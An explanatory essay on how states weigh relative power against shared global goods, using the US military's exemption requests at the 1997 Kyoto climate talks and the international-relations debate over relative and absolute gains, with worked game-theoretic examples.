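# National power and shared global goods in security policy

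## What does it mean to trade national power for a shared global good?

In November 1997, shortly before governments met in Kyoto to agree a treaty on greenhouse gases, Clinton administration officials had to decide whether the treaty should count the fuel that American armed forces burn. According to an internal paper, *Climate Treaty* (1997), the Department of Defense had asked for a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, but no other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department strongly resisted raising the matter in Kyoto at all. Counting military fuel could lead pilots to fly less, which would leave them less ready to fight. But exempting one country's armed forces would weaken the treaty, and other countries might want exemptions too.

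Governments also face this kind of choice outside climate policy. Defence ministries, militaries and intelligence agencies exist to protect their state's position against rivals, but some measures that keep everyone safe can require a state to give up part of that position. Limiting nuclear weapons, sharing information about disease outbreaks and showing restraint in developing advanced AI can all involve this trade-off.

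### The basic terms

Relative power is a state's military, economic and technological strength compared with that of its rivals. If two navies of equal size each launch ten ships, both become stronger but neither gains relative power. A cap on fuel for training weakens an air force, but it reduces the state's relative power only if rival air forces keep up their own training.

A global public good benefits every country, and no country can be excluded from it. A stable climate is the usual example. When a coal plant in Ohio closes, warming slows in Bangladesh too, whether or not Bangladesh contributed. Countries can therefore free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as when a country keeps its coal plants running while its neighbours close theirs.

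A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. Lowering such a risk is a global public good. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) asked whose survival a security policy is meant to protect. National security protects the state. Sears proposed a separate frame for protecting humankind, and argued that the national frame could make threats to all of humanity worse. For instance, a state that responds to a shared danger by arming against its neighbours adds to the danger.

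The national security establishment consists of the officials and bodies that make and carry out a state's security policy: the defence ministry, armed forces, intelligence agencies, security council staff and their advisers. In Washington in 1997 it was mainly the Pentagon, the uniformed services and the National Security Council staff. The State Department was less central but became closely involved when a treaty affected the military. In *COVID-19 and Climate Change Will Change the Definition of National Security*, Patrick (2020) described most American national security professionals as self-styled realists who have a hard time acknowledging dangers that involve no violence. He called a virus and a warming climate "threats without a threatener". Patrick, an experienced observer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, was giving his own judgement and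 offered no survey to support it.

### Three reasons for refusing

A state may decline to contribute to a public good because it would have to give up too much, because others will contribute anyway, or because a rival would gain an advantage. Only the last reason is about relative power, and politicians seldom separate it from the other two.

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, combines concerns about cost, free riding and possibly relative power. Senators agreed to it five months before the Kyoto treaty. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound industrial countries without also binding developing countries in the same period. The job losses and higher energy bills it warned of are costs. Its objection to exempting 129 developing countries is about free riding, from the viewpoint of a country that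 expects to pay. Its mention of "trade disadvantages" is the closest it comes to a concern about relative power. But its examples of exempt countries include Mexico, Brazil and South Korea, an American military ally, as well as China. The senators may have been thinking of a rival state, or of foreign competitors undercutting American firms.

Suppose an emissions cut by either of two states, A and B, brings each of them a benefit worth 4, and the state making the cut gives up 6. If both cut, each gains 8 and gives up 6, for a net gain of 2.

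- Raise A's cost to 9. Now A loses 1 even if B does its full share, and A refuses because the cost is too high.
- Put A's cost back to 6. Joint action leaves A 2 ahead, but if B cuts alone A gets 4 for nothing. A is tempted to free ride. It also has to fear that B will do the same, since cutting alone would leave A 2 behind.
- Keep A's cost at 6, let B make its cut for 5, and suppose that inspectors would catch either side cheating. Both states gain, A by 2 and B by 3. If A still refuses, it is because B would come out further ahead.

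Each refusal calls for a different remedy. Cheaper technology or a smaller commitment helps with the first. Free riding calls for verification (checking that the other parties to an agreement comply) and usually some penalty for cheating. A government that objects to its rival's larger gain would want different terms, because verification and penalties don't help when everyone is already complying and better off. Scholars of international relations have long disputed how often states refuse for this reason.

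The free-riding argument was the most prominent in the Kyoto debate. The economist Scott Barrett noted in 1998 that President Clinton would not send the treaty to the Senate without "meaningful participation" from key developing countries. The news agency IPS described developing countries' participation as the main issue in Congress, and reported that a coalition of conservative lawmakers and former foreign policy officials had recently added the charge that the treaty would hamstring American military operations. When advocates add a security argument late, to objections they already held, it is hard to know how much it influences their position.

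In a September 1997 letter to Strobe Talbott, his counterpart at the State Department, the deputy secretary of defense supported the president's effort on climate change, whose effects he called dangerous to the nation and the world (Department of Defense, 1997). But he insisted that the treaty preserve the country's ability to conduct military operations with trained forces. An internal fact sheet from the following year, *Climate Treaty and National Security* (1998), gives the administration's aims in more detail: no country should hesitate to join a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission for fear of exceeding its emissions limit, allies should have no reason to withhold fuel, and American forces should stay ready.

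Neither document mentions a rival, though there was a case for mentioning China. Kyoto set an emissions target for the United States but none for China, so a limit on American training flights would have had no Chinese equivalent. Readiness is part of military strength, so relative power was at stake to some degree, whether or not anyone said so. This is still weaker evidence than a memo weighing what China would gain.

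### Made, resisted or dismissed

When a shared good conflicts with a state's relative power, officials can respond in three ways. They can make the trade-off, knowingly accepting a loss of relative power for the sake of the shared good. They can resist it, recognising the conflict but protecting relative power. Or they can dismiss it, denying either that the two aims conflict or that the shared good is their concern. To classify a case, we need to know what officials said in private and in public, what they gave up, and whether it had military value.

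An agency's public statements can suggest a different answer from its private negotiating position. In public, the Department of Defense presented climate action and military readiness as compatible aims. Sherri Goodman, the Pentagon's senior environmental official, told a Washington conference that the department must reduce emissions from its day-to-day operations and training in a way consistent with national security, as DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported. Someone who had only these statements would conclude that the Pentagon saw no conflict and would classify the case as "dismissed." But in the private negotiations of 1997, the department wanted operations and training exempt, which puts the case much closer to "resisted." Goodman's public remarks were not false, and "consistent with national security" left room for the exemption, but they gave little indication that her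 department was asking for one.

Private papers also call for some suspicion, because officials write them to win arguments. In March 1998, critics were running advertisements claiming that Kyoto would hurt the armed forces. In *Climate Change/Military*, Steinberg, Stern and colleagues (1998) advised Clinton to announce that he would oppose emissions limits on military operations and training at home. They told him that if he did so, the uniformed services would publicly express confidence that climate policy could protect readiness. That confidence depended on a concession, but a historian who later found it in a transcript could easily mistake it for an independent military judgement. The memo also shows the White House weighing readiness and domestic politics together, so it is risky to attribute the recommendation to relative power alone.

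Dismissal is the hardest of the three to establish because one must first show that the two aims conflict, and sometimes they are compatible. The deputy secretary's letter pointed out that using less energy can save money and help operations. An official who says this about heating a barracks isn't dismissing a trade-off, because there is none in that case.

The other form of dismissal, treating the shared good as somebody else's job, tends to show up in how a government assigns responsibility. Patrick's example is from 2018, when John Bolton, then national security adviser, abolished the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefence. Responsibility for pandemics passed to the health department, which had limited authority to convene other agencies. A less obvious form of dismissal is to accept the danger but treat it as part of the contest with rivals.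 The Quincy Institute, in *Climate Change* (2021), accused the Pentagon of this, citing a Defense Department report that described the warming Arctic as a new frontier of geostrategic competition. The institute was campaigning for Washington to put climate ahead of rivalry with China, so its reading is partisan, though the quoted words are the department's own.

### Why a cheap sacrifice is weak evidence

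A government that keeps its treaties has not necessarily given up much to do so. States choose which treaties to sign, and most treaties ask them for only modest departures from what they would have done anyway. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She finds few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, overlooking that orchestras that rehearse less choose easier music.

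On this view, the measure that matters is the depth of cooperation, Downs and his co-authors' term for how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. In their model of two states cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can uphold a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot uphold a cut much above 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and Downs and his co-authors admitted that any real estimate of depth is crude, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement.

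By this measure, Kyoto would have required a substantial cut from the United States, which never ratified it. Barrett gives the American target as 93 per cent of 1990 emissions, compared with projected emissions of 104 per cent of the 1990 level in 2000.

Some of what the Pentagon could offer required much less sacrifice. Goodman publicly credited "energy conservation innovations" for a 36 per cent fall in the department's energy use since 1990. The internal fact sheet of 1998, which gave a figure of 25 per cent, credited better energy management and the closure of bases. Closing a base does reduce emissions, but the Pentagon was shrinking after the Cold War anyway. The internal paper of November 1997 contains a better example. The Pentagon wanted emissions from American bases overseas to count as American, which could look like a sacrifice. The paper expected some countries to welcome this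 as a sign that the United States was accepting responsibility, but warned that they might object on learning that it would make the American target easier to meet, because the number of troops abroad had already fallen.

The military value of a concession is separate from its financial cost. A government can spend a great deal dismantling missiles that its generals no longer want without becoming weaker relative to its rivals. Giving up the secrecy of a test site can weaken it considerably, even though doing so costs little.

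The same caution applies to refusals. Military operations and training produced 0.8 per cent of American carbon emissions, according to the memo to Clinton, and his advisers expected an exemption to have only a marginal effect on meeting the national target. The White House's willingness to protect the armed forces is therefore almost no evidence of what it would have done if the military's share had been twenty times larger.

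### Whose choice, and whose records

Phrases like "the United States resisted" hide a lot of internal disagreement. Foreign ministries, militaries, scientists and political leaders often want different things, and even when two of them agree, their reasons may differ. The State Department's objection to seeking an exemption at Kyoto seems to have been largely tactical. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation, apparently thought that trying and failing would do more political damage at home than not trying. Todd Stern and Katie McGinty, both White House aides, appeared to agree with him. Four months later, all three supported a domestic exemption for military operations and training because the politics were different, though their views on the climate and the armed forces had not obviously changed.

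Officials within a defence ministry also differ in their views. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, describes Goodman as a major advocate of making environmental security part of national security policy. The policy group NCPA reported that she also joined the leaders of the four services in requesting the exemption. Naming the office that took a position is usually more accurate than attributing it to a whole state.

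We know these details because American records become public. Those records can change the accepted account. The press reported that American lobbying had won militaries a large exemption from Kyoto, but Burkely Hermann, whose commentary for the archive is quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022), found from the internal papers that the exemptions were narrower than either the Pentagon or the treaty's critics would have liked. Release can also take a long time. The U.S. Department of State's *Statement of the United States of America* (1997), which American diplomats gave to the Russian delegation that October to explain their concern about military emissions, carries a release stamp from January 2014. Anyone can now read what Washington told the Russians, but not necessarily what the Russian delegation reported back to Moscow.

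Most of the declassified evidence on choices like these is American, which skews comparisons between countries. Researchers studying China or Russia often have to rely on public statements and outcomes, and the Pentagon's case shows how misleading public statements can be. The United States may look more divided or more cynical than other countries only because outsiders can read its internal records. The American records are also selective, since reviewers decide what to release and researchers request what already interests them.

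The United States may also be an unusual case. It has forces stationed around the world, so its military has more to lose from limits on operations than most others do, and its Senate can block a treaty. A pattern in American documents might come from either of those facts, in which case it would be a mistake to expect the same pattern in China.

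## When does concern for relative power block cooperation?

In the last version of the earlier emissions example, the deal left state A better off by 2 and state B better off by 3. A's absolute gain is 2, the amount it gets regardless of what B gets. Its relative gain is its own gain minus B's, or -1. If A rejects the deal, it gives up 2 to stop B from getting 3. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, international relations scholars debated whether and when governments do this.

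### Why a state might refuse to gain

Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known statement of the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the main text of structural realism, which explains states' behavior by the absence of any authority above them. He argued that states that feel insecure must ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both sides will gain from a deal, because one side may use its larger share to damage or destroy the other. A state with little to fear from its partner has much less reason to ask who will gain more.

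Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod were the leading figures on the other side, usually called neoliberal institutionalism. They accepted that states are self-interested and that no world government can make them keep their promises, but still expected a good deal of cooperation. In a 1995 defense of the school, Keohane and Martin added that institutionalists expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests.

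Their main tool was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The political scientist Steven Miller gives typical numbers in an essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Over three rounds, each player loses 15 if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate.

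States that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) illustrates this institutionalist argument with a state that threatens to shoot down another's spy satellites if its own are shot down. The threat works only if both sides care enough about the future, a condition institutionalists call the shadow of the future. International institutions can help by making meetings regular and cheating easier to spot.

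Joseph Grieco replied that this dealt with only half the problem. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) he argued that the institutionalists had misunderstood the realist analysis of anarchy (the lack of a world government) and therefore its effect on states' willingness to cooperate. They had worried about partners who cheat. Grieco's states also worry about partners who keep every promise and come out ahead, because today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

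U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. In the emissions deal V is 2 and W is 3, so U is 2 − k, and A refuses if k is above 2. Grieco expected k to be lower between long-standing allies than between adversaries, but never zero.

The formula makes the argument precise, but the argument is still hard to test because nobody can observe k directly. If a scholar infers a high k from a state's refusal to cooperate, that high k cannot also explain the refusal.

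### A two-state example

Grieco's idea can be applied to a shared good with some simple arithmetic. The numbers here are only an illustration. Two rival states can each contribute to something that benefits both. Each contribution gives both states a benefit b and costs its maker c. A state puts weight r on the gap between itself and its rival, and weight 1 − r on its own gain. (This is Grieco's formula in another form, with k equal to r divided by 1 − r.)

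Suppose one state contributes. Its own position changes by b − c. Its rival also receives b, so the benefit drops out of the gap, and the contributor falls behind by exactly c. The contribution is worth making if

(1 − r)(b − c) − rc > 0

which simplifies to (1 − r)b > c. The condition is the same whether or not the rival contributes. With b = 10 and c = 4, contributing is the better choice as long as r is below 0.6.

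| Weight on the gap (r) | Both contribute | Only the rival contributes | Only this state contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 4.6 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

At r = 0.7 the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers to let the other contribute, so neither does and both get 0, although each would value joint action at 4.8. The common interest disappears only at r = 1, where each state cares only about the gap and the rivals' gains and losses cancel exactly. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) points out that benefits that states share evenly give nobody a relative gain. Few pairs of states are likely to be at r = 1. An Open University course on China and the USA describes most international relationships as a mixture of conflict and cooperation whose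 balance can change over time.

When r is between 0.6 and 1, the institutionalists' remedy can still work. If each state threatens to stop contributing for good if the other ever does, cooperation survives at r = 0.7 as long as both value the next round at 17 per cent or more of the present one. At r = 0.9, they must value it at 65 per cent or more. Even states that care a great deal about the gap can therefore cooperate, but they must be more patient and able to see what the other is doing.

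A state stops contributing when r exceeds 1 − c/b, so the threshold rises as the benefit grows relative to the cost. If the cost is 4 and the benefit is 100 rather than 10, as it might be for a measure that prevents a catastrophe, the state contributes unless r is above 0.96. This holds only if officials believe the danger is real. If they think there is only a 3 per cent chance that it is, the expected benefit falls to 3, which is less than the cost. They then refuse even at r = 0, and to outside observers their refusal looks the same as one based on rivalry.

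The example also assumes that the whole cost reduces the state's power, which isn't true of dismantling surplus missiles. If only 1 of the 4 units of cost counts towards the power gap, the state contributes at any r below about 0.86. Negotiators may make more progress by finding measures that take little from a state's power than by trying to persuade its government to care less about its rival.

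### One rival or many

Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and examined how much difference this would make. He found that concern for relative gains does impede cooperation between two states, and that it helps justify treating international anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But it matters much less if the states' absolute gains did not already put them in a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. He concluded that relative gains could not sustain the realist critique of cooperation theory, though they might affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

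When the benefit is b = 10 and the cost is c = 4, each state gains by contributing, and a mild concern for the gap between them (r = 0.2, say) doesn't change that. In the original emissions example, b = 4 and c = 6, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma even at r = 0. At that level, they can cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation if they value the next round at least 50 per cent as much as the present one. At r = 0.2, the threshold rises to 64 per cent.

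A trade agreement whose benefits go only to its members better illustrates Snidal's finding about the number of states. If the agreement gives A 2 and B 3, as in the earlier deal, and they are the only states that matter, A falls behind by 1. If there is also a third state of equal importance that has no part in the deal, A's rivals gain 1.5 on average, which puts A 0.5 ahead of the average rival. With ten other states instead of two, A is 1.7 ahead. A still falls behind B, but it gains on every other state, and if it stayed out, others could make the same kind of deal without it.

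In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a three-way exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument when he should have confronted it. Snidal replied with a further proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

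A proof of that kind shows what follows from a model, but not how many rivals a government actually worries about. Averaging over ten rivals makes sense if all ten are dangerous. But a defence ministry that plans mostly against one adversary is close to the two-state case, however many countries are negotiating.

A global public good also benefits states that don't contribute, which raises another difficulty. Suppose that two of eleven states contribute, with b = 10 and c = 4 as before. Each contributor ends up with 16 and each bystander with 20, so the contributors stay even with each other but fall 4 behind everyone else. Unlike in the trade agreement, having more states involved does not protect the contributors from this relative loss. How much the loss matters depends on who the bystanders are. The United States and the Soviet Union could both lose some of their lead over Belgium without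 much risk. If the bystander is nearly as strong as the contributors, they have good reason to insist that it join.

### When force is cheap

Robert Powell thought the debate had gone wrong by treating concern for the gap as something states bring to the negotiation, as Grieco and Snidal both did. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) uses a simple game to trace changes in states' behaviour, including how much they seem to care about relative gains, to changes in the constraints they face. Miller's essay explains the idea by comparison with economics. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopolist or one of a thousand competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to its situation.

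In Powell's account, the main constraint on states is how much they would lose by fighting. If the losses would be small enough to make war a real option, a partner that gains more from a deal can later use that advantage to threaten the other state, so even a state that wants only to be better off has to worry about the partner's larger gain. If war would be ruinous, that advantage is hard to use, and the state can take the deal.

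Invented figures can illustrate the mechanism in a much simpler setting than Powell's. A and B are equally strong and hold equal shares of territory worth 100. An agreement would give A 5 and B 8. B would use its lead to raise its chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent, and the winner would take everything.

- Suppose that war would cost each side 20. B could expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, which is worse than the 50 it already holds. Its threats are empty, and A should sign.
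- Suppose that war would cost each side only 4. B could now expect 56, so it can credibly demand at least 6 more than it has. A would gain 5 from the agreement and lose 6 or more afterwards, so A should refuse.

A doesn't mind B's success for its own sake in either case, but in the second case it behaves as Waltz predicted. Waltz's condition that states must feel insecure is closely related to Powell's condition about the cost of war. Powell's has the advantage that an outsider can try to judge it without asking how officials feel.

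A memo in which officials object to a rival's larger gain is evidence that they were concerned about relative gains. On Powell's account, that concern itself needs explaining, and the cause may be a recent change in weapons or geography that made an attack easier. The same officials might drop the objection if the danger passed.

An essay published by E-International Relations draws an optimistic conclusion from the same reasoning, arguing that absolute gains are coming to matter more because globalisation makes conflict more damaging. This is plausible for two countries that depend about equally on each other's trade. But if one country depends much less on that trade, it can use it to put pressure on the other, which may start counting relative gains for that reason.

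Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons why states care about relative gains. One possible reason is coercion short of war. A stronger partner can impose its preferences in trade or diplomacy without threatening to invade. Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations* (1990) dealt with trade rules between Europe and the United States, whose governments were not planning to fight one another. If relative gains mattered in those talks, the cost of war cannot be the only reason states care about them.

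The United States and the Soviet Union each minded small advantages to the other a great deal. On the simplest reading of Powell, neither should have, because nuclear weapons would have made war between them about as destructive as war can be. One explanation is that some advantages threaten to change how much harm a war would do. A defence that could stop most incoming missiles, for example, would reduce the harm to the side that had it. Powell's condition would then explain why nuclear rivals might cooperate easily on fisheries but with great difficulty on missile defence.

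By 1993 the realist and neoliberal positions were closer than their labels suggest. Powell and Snidal each presented their work as drawing on both. Charles Glaser, a realist, argued soon afterwards that realism, properly understood, predicts cooperation in some circumstances.

### Disagreement over terms

Negotiations can also fail when neither state cares how well the other does. In his article, Fearon notes that there are always many ways to write a treaty, so two states may both prefer any of several versions to no treaty and still disagree about which one to sign. He argues that the institutionalists used a model of enforcement where they needed a model of bargaining, because states have to settle the terms before they can enforce them.

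In Fearon's own model there are two possible deals, worth x and y a year to state 1, which prefers x, and 1 − x and 1 − y to state 2, which prefers the other. Each holds out in the hope that its opponent will give way. While they wait, they pay yearly costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. If they do not settle immediately, the average delay is

(x − y) / (d[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where d is the rate at which both states discount the future. Take x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and costs of 0.5 each. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the states can expect to wait two and a half years. At 2 per cent they can expect to wait twelve and a half.

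The more patient states are, then, the longer they hold out, because a state that cares about the distant future values a better deal more and loses less from a year's delay. This weakens the case for the institutionalists' main recommendation, which is to lengthen the shadow of the future. A longer shadow makes an agreement easier to keep, but it also gives each side a reason to fight harder over the terms, particularly when the terms will last. Uncertainty adds another reason to delay. In a second version of the model, neither state knows how much the other suffers from having no deal. Those that suffer least hold out longest, so even a state that badly needs an agreement may delay to look as though it doesn't.

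Fearon's main historical case is the arms race of the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred the risk of an unrestrained race to any agreement they could imagine with Moscow. Fearon thought that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were holding out for better terms. Dulles wrote in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He argued that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished."

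The memo is good evidence that Dulles expected time to be on his side. It less clearly favours bargaining over relative gains as the explanation. Dulles wanted to keep an American advantage, as a realist would expect, but the word "cheaply" suggests that he would have given it up for enough in return, which fits Fearon's account. Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing what offer, if any, he would have accepted.

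In principle, a mediator can test whether a state is refusing a deal to get more for itself or because its rival would gain more, by improving the offer for both sides but improving it more for the rival. Suppose A has refused a deal worth 2 to itself and 3 to B, and the mediator now offers one worth 4 to A and 7 to B. If A was holding out for a larger gain, it should prefer the new offer. If A refused the first deal because of the gap, it will like the second even less. Real negotiations rarely allow such a clean comparison, but records of what a government asked for when it refused can come close. For example, President Clinton's condition for sending the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate was a demand for different terms.

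Fearon also asked what a relative-gains problem requires. First, the states must be unable to promise that they won't use their gains to extract more later. Tit-for-tat retaliation may not help with this, because a state that has fallen behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. Second, they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that keeps the balance between them. In the territorial example the agreement was worth 13 in total. If B handed over 1.5, each would have 6.5, neither would have a lead to exploit, and the objection would vanish. Fearon complained that those who stress relative gains had not explained why states would fail to do this. If the answer is that they cannot agree on the division, the obstacle is partly a bargaining problem after all. (He allowed one exception: very cautious states that cannot foresee how the gains will fall might prefer to have no deal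 at all.)

Grieco replied, in a passage Fearon quotes, that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to suppose they will routinely bargain their concerns away. Fearon thought this was mere assertion. But Grieco's argument is stronger for some goods than for others. A government can pay cash to even out the benefits of a tariff deal, but if its rival has learned how to build a quieter submarine, cash will restore the balance only if it buys something of equal military use.

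Miller goes further than Fearon and treats all gains as relative. When two states divide a dollar or disputed land, more for one means less for the other. India gave up land it had hoped to get when it and China confirmed the existing line along their border in 1993, though it may have benefited from better relations afterwards. The argument works well for land, but a stable climate is different because India's benefit from it does not reduce China's. The two can still have a real conflict over how to divide the cost, but a government that pays more than its share may be much better off than it would be with no agreement.

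When several states negotiate, one that holds out runs the extra risk that the others may go ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the talks that led to the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed members of the European Community to a single market. The threat is weaker when the benefits reach every state, including any left out.

Counts of failed negotiations can mislead because they mostly leave out deals that governments thought they could not enforce. Governments have no reason to bargain seriously over such deals, and those that officials dismiss leave fewer records. Most serious talks are therefore ones in which checking compliance looked possible, so when they break down, disputes over terms will seem to be the usual cause.

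Bargaining has since become the standard way to think about conflict. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining that leaves every side worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting. They note that this view has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. Waltz's question is still part of this view, but it now concerns whether a state that gains strength from an agreement can be trusted not to use that strength to reopen it.

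### Do people care about relative gains?

Models show what would happen if governments cared about relative gains, but they are not evidence that anyone does. Some researchers have therefore asked individuals to choose. In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), David Rousseau studied what makes relative gains salient to people.

In *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim report a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans. They varied whether a trade policy would help or hurt people in the United States and in the partner country, and asked respondents whether they would support it. Respondents gave more weight to gains for Americans than to gains for foreigners. Those who saw the world as highly competitive even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

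Waltz and Powell needed to assume only that states compare gains because a stronger rival might later harm them. But some of Mutz and Kim's respondents wanted the trading partner to lose even though nobody had told them it would spend its profits on weapons. If voters feel this way, a politician may oppose a mutually beneficial treaty for fear of losing their votes, even when the country's security is not at stake.

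The experiment is weaker evidence about the national security establishment. Members of the public answering a questionnaire have no responsibility for the result and no classified estimate of what a rival could do with its gains. A defence official has both, and must compare the two countries' gains as part of the job, whether or not it comes naturally. The official might therefore reject a deal that most voters would accept, because the rival's gain has a military use they have never heard of, or accept a deal that voters dislike, because the rival's larger gain has no military use. The topic also matters, since people who resent a foreign country's success in trade may feel quite differently about its success in controlling an epidemic.

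## What did militaries do when climate treaties touched their operations?

The Pentagon's request for a blanket exemption from the Kyoto treaty failed inside the American government. Instead of appealing, the department offered to work with other agencies on narrower measures. According to *Climate Treaty*, the internal paper of November 1997, it wanted four things:

- The treaty would not limit military bunker fuels, which ships and aircraft burn on international journeys.
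- Emissions from American bases abroad would count as American.
- Governments at Kyoto would agree to exempt multilateral military operations, such as peacekeeping, collective self-defence and humanitarian relief.
- The administration would promise to exempt operations and training from any limits it later imposed at home.

Pentagon officials interpreted the third demand broadly, to include all overseas training. They rejected a version limited to emergencies, which other agencies could have supported. Several agencies opposed the fourth demand, partly because nobody had yet worked out the rest of a domestic scheme.

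In his September letter, the deputy secretary of defense had originally asked for protection for weapons, space systems and training, but not for buildings or ordinary vehicles, because the Department of Defense already expected those to become more efficient.

Sperling, McGinty and colleagues (1997) told President Clinton in *Kyoto*, a memo of 30 November, that a treaty clause exempting "surge operations" now looked out of reach. These were sudden large deployments such as Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. American negotiators were exploring weaker alternatives, including a formal decision by the countries at the conference. The Pentagon had told the White House in writing the week before that it would accept such a decision, but that without one the United States should not join the treaty. This is the clearest sign in the papers that the department was resisting a trade-off,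 since it would have given up the whole agreement to protect its operations. Clinton's aides warned him that he might have to choose between the agreement and protecting those operations.

### The negotiations in Kyoto

Mark Hambley, a member of the American delegation, sent regular reports to Washington. One of them, *Third Conference of the Parties to the Climate Convention, Update No. 3* (Hambley, 1997), included notes on how two American officers, Captain Weaver and Lieutenant Colonel Salomon, presented the proposal on 1 December. They first showed a draft to lawyers from friendly countries. Two of the draft's three points did not mention armed forces, which confused the Japanese and New Zealand lawyers until the Americans explained that the wording was tactical.

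Later that afternoon, the officers met two negotiators for the European Union, one British and one German. The British negotiator, Dr Penman, doubted that military emissions amounted to much and wondered why Washington was raising them at such a high level. He suggested leaving the matter to a technical committee after the conference. The officers replied that the principle mattered more than the quantity. During the build-up to the Gulf War, they said, refuelling American aircraft had accounted for a substantial part of one allied country's total fuel consumption. If the treaty counted such fuel against the host country, the host might hesitate to supply it.

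Hambley's *Update No. 4* described the exemption as "very problematic" by 3 December, when the delegation was trying to present it as a question of accounting method. The proposal failed at the conference two days later. China and Russia objected, and *Update No. 6* called the EU "not particularly helpful", apparently because of Swedish and German misgivings. Chinese negotiators soon accepted the idea with some changes to the wording, so their objection is poor evidence that Beijing was trying to weaken American forces. Beijing may have objected in the hope of getting something in return.

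The conference adopted a version of the proposal on 11 December. The Pentagon did not get its first request, but it won most of its fallback demands. On 19 December, the State Department cabled American diplomats around the world that the Pentagon had achieved three objectives at Kyoto, which the department considered "a major victory".

### What Kyoto exempted

The decision treated different military emissions differently. The American fact sheet of November 1998, *Climate Treaty and National Security*, explains how:

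| Source of emissions | Treatment |
|---|---|
| International bunker fuels, military or civilian | Outside national totals, but in a separate report |
| Multilateral operations under the UN Charter | Outside national totals, but in a separate report |
| Other operations and training abroad | Inside national totals; the countries involved can agree how to divide them, and otherwise the host counts them |
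| Operations and training at home | Inside national totals |
| Buildings and ordinary vehicles | Inside national totals |

Excluding bunker fuels conceded little to the armed forces, because existing guidelines already kept these fuels out of national totals, including those used by airlines and cargo ships. The second exemption was new, but its scope was unclear. Steinberg and colleagues told Clinton that it would cover operations like the 1983 invasion of Grenada. NCPA, which opposed the treaty, cited Grenada as an example of how little the exemption covered.

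Under the Kyoto decision, a tank exercise in Texas would have counted towards the American total, and countries had to report even the exempt categories separately. Campaigners often wrongly describe the result as a complete exemption. The Global Policy Forum wrote of an American demand to free military operations from all "measurement or reductions", and called the result a "gigantic concession". The Oakland Institute claims that Kyoto exempted military emissions from annual reporting.

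Some of the confusion may come from a separate policy, the domestic exemption. By November 1998 the Clinton administration had decided that its own measures to cut emissions must not impair military operations or training. Emissions from those activities would still have counted towards the national target, so civilians would have had to make larger cuts to meet it.

### How much was at stake

The difference would have been small. The Pentagon used about 72 per cent of the federal government's energy, but the federal government used just under 2 per cent of the national total. The Pentagon therefore used about 1.4 per cent of the country's energy, which matches the share of carbon emissions that Clinton's advisers gave him. Operations and training produced 58 per cent of the department's emissions, or about 0.8 per cent of the country's.

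Vice President Gore told the conference that the United States was committed to cutting its emissions by nearly 30 per cent from their projected level in 2010. If military operations and training had made no cut, everyone else would have had to cut by about 30.2 per cent instead of 30. Sperling and colleagues mentioned a new official projection that raised the forecast for American carbon emissions in 2010 by 5 per cent. That increase was about six times as large as all the emissions from military operations and training.

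These figures also cast doubt on one of the Pentagon's arguments. The Ashbrook Center's *Global Warming vs. US National Security*, an opinion piece from the period, cites an internal Pentagon memo on the effects of a 10 per cent cut in fuel. According to the memo, the cut would reduce flying hours and time at sea and leave ground forces less prepared, making it hard to carry out the national security strategy. A cut imposed on training may well have these effects, but Kyoto set a target for the country, not for its armed forces, and the government could have made the cuts elsewhere with almost no effect on the national target.

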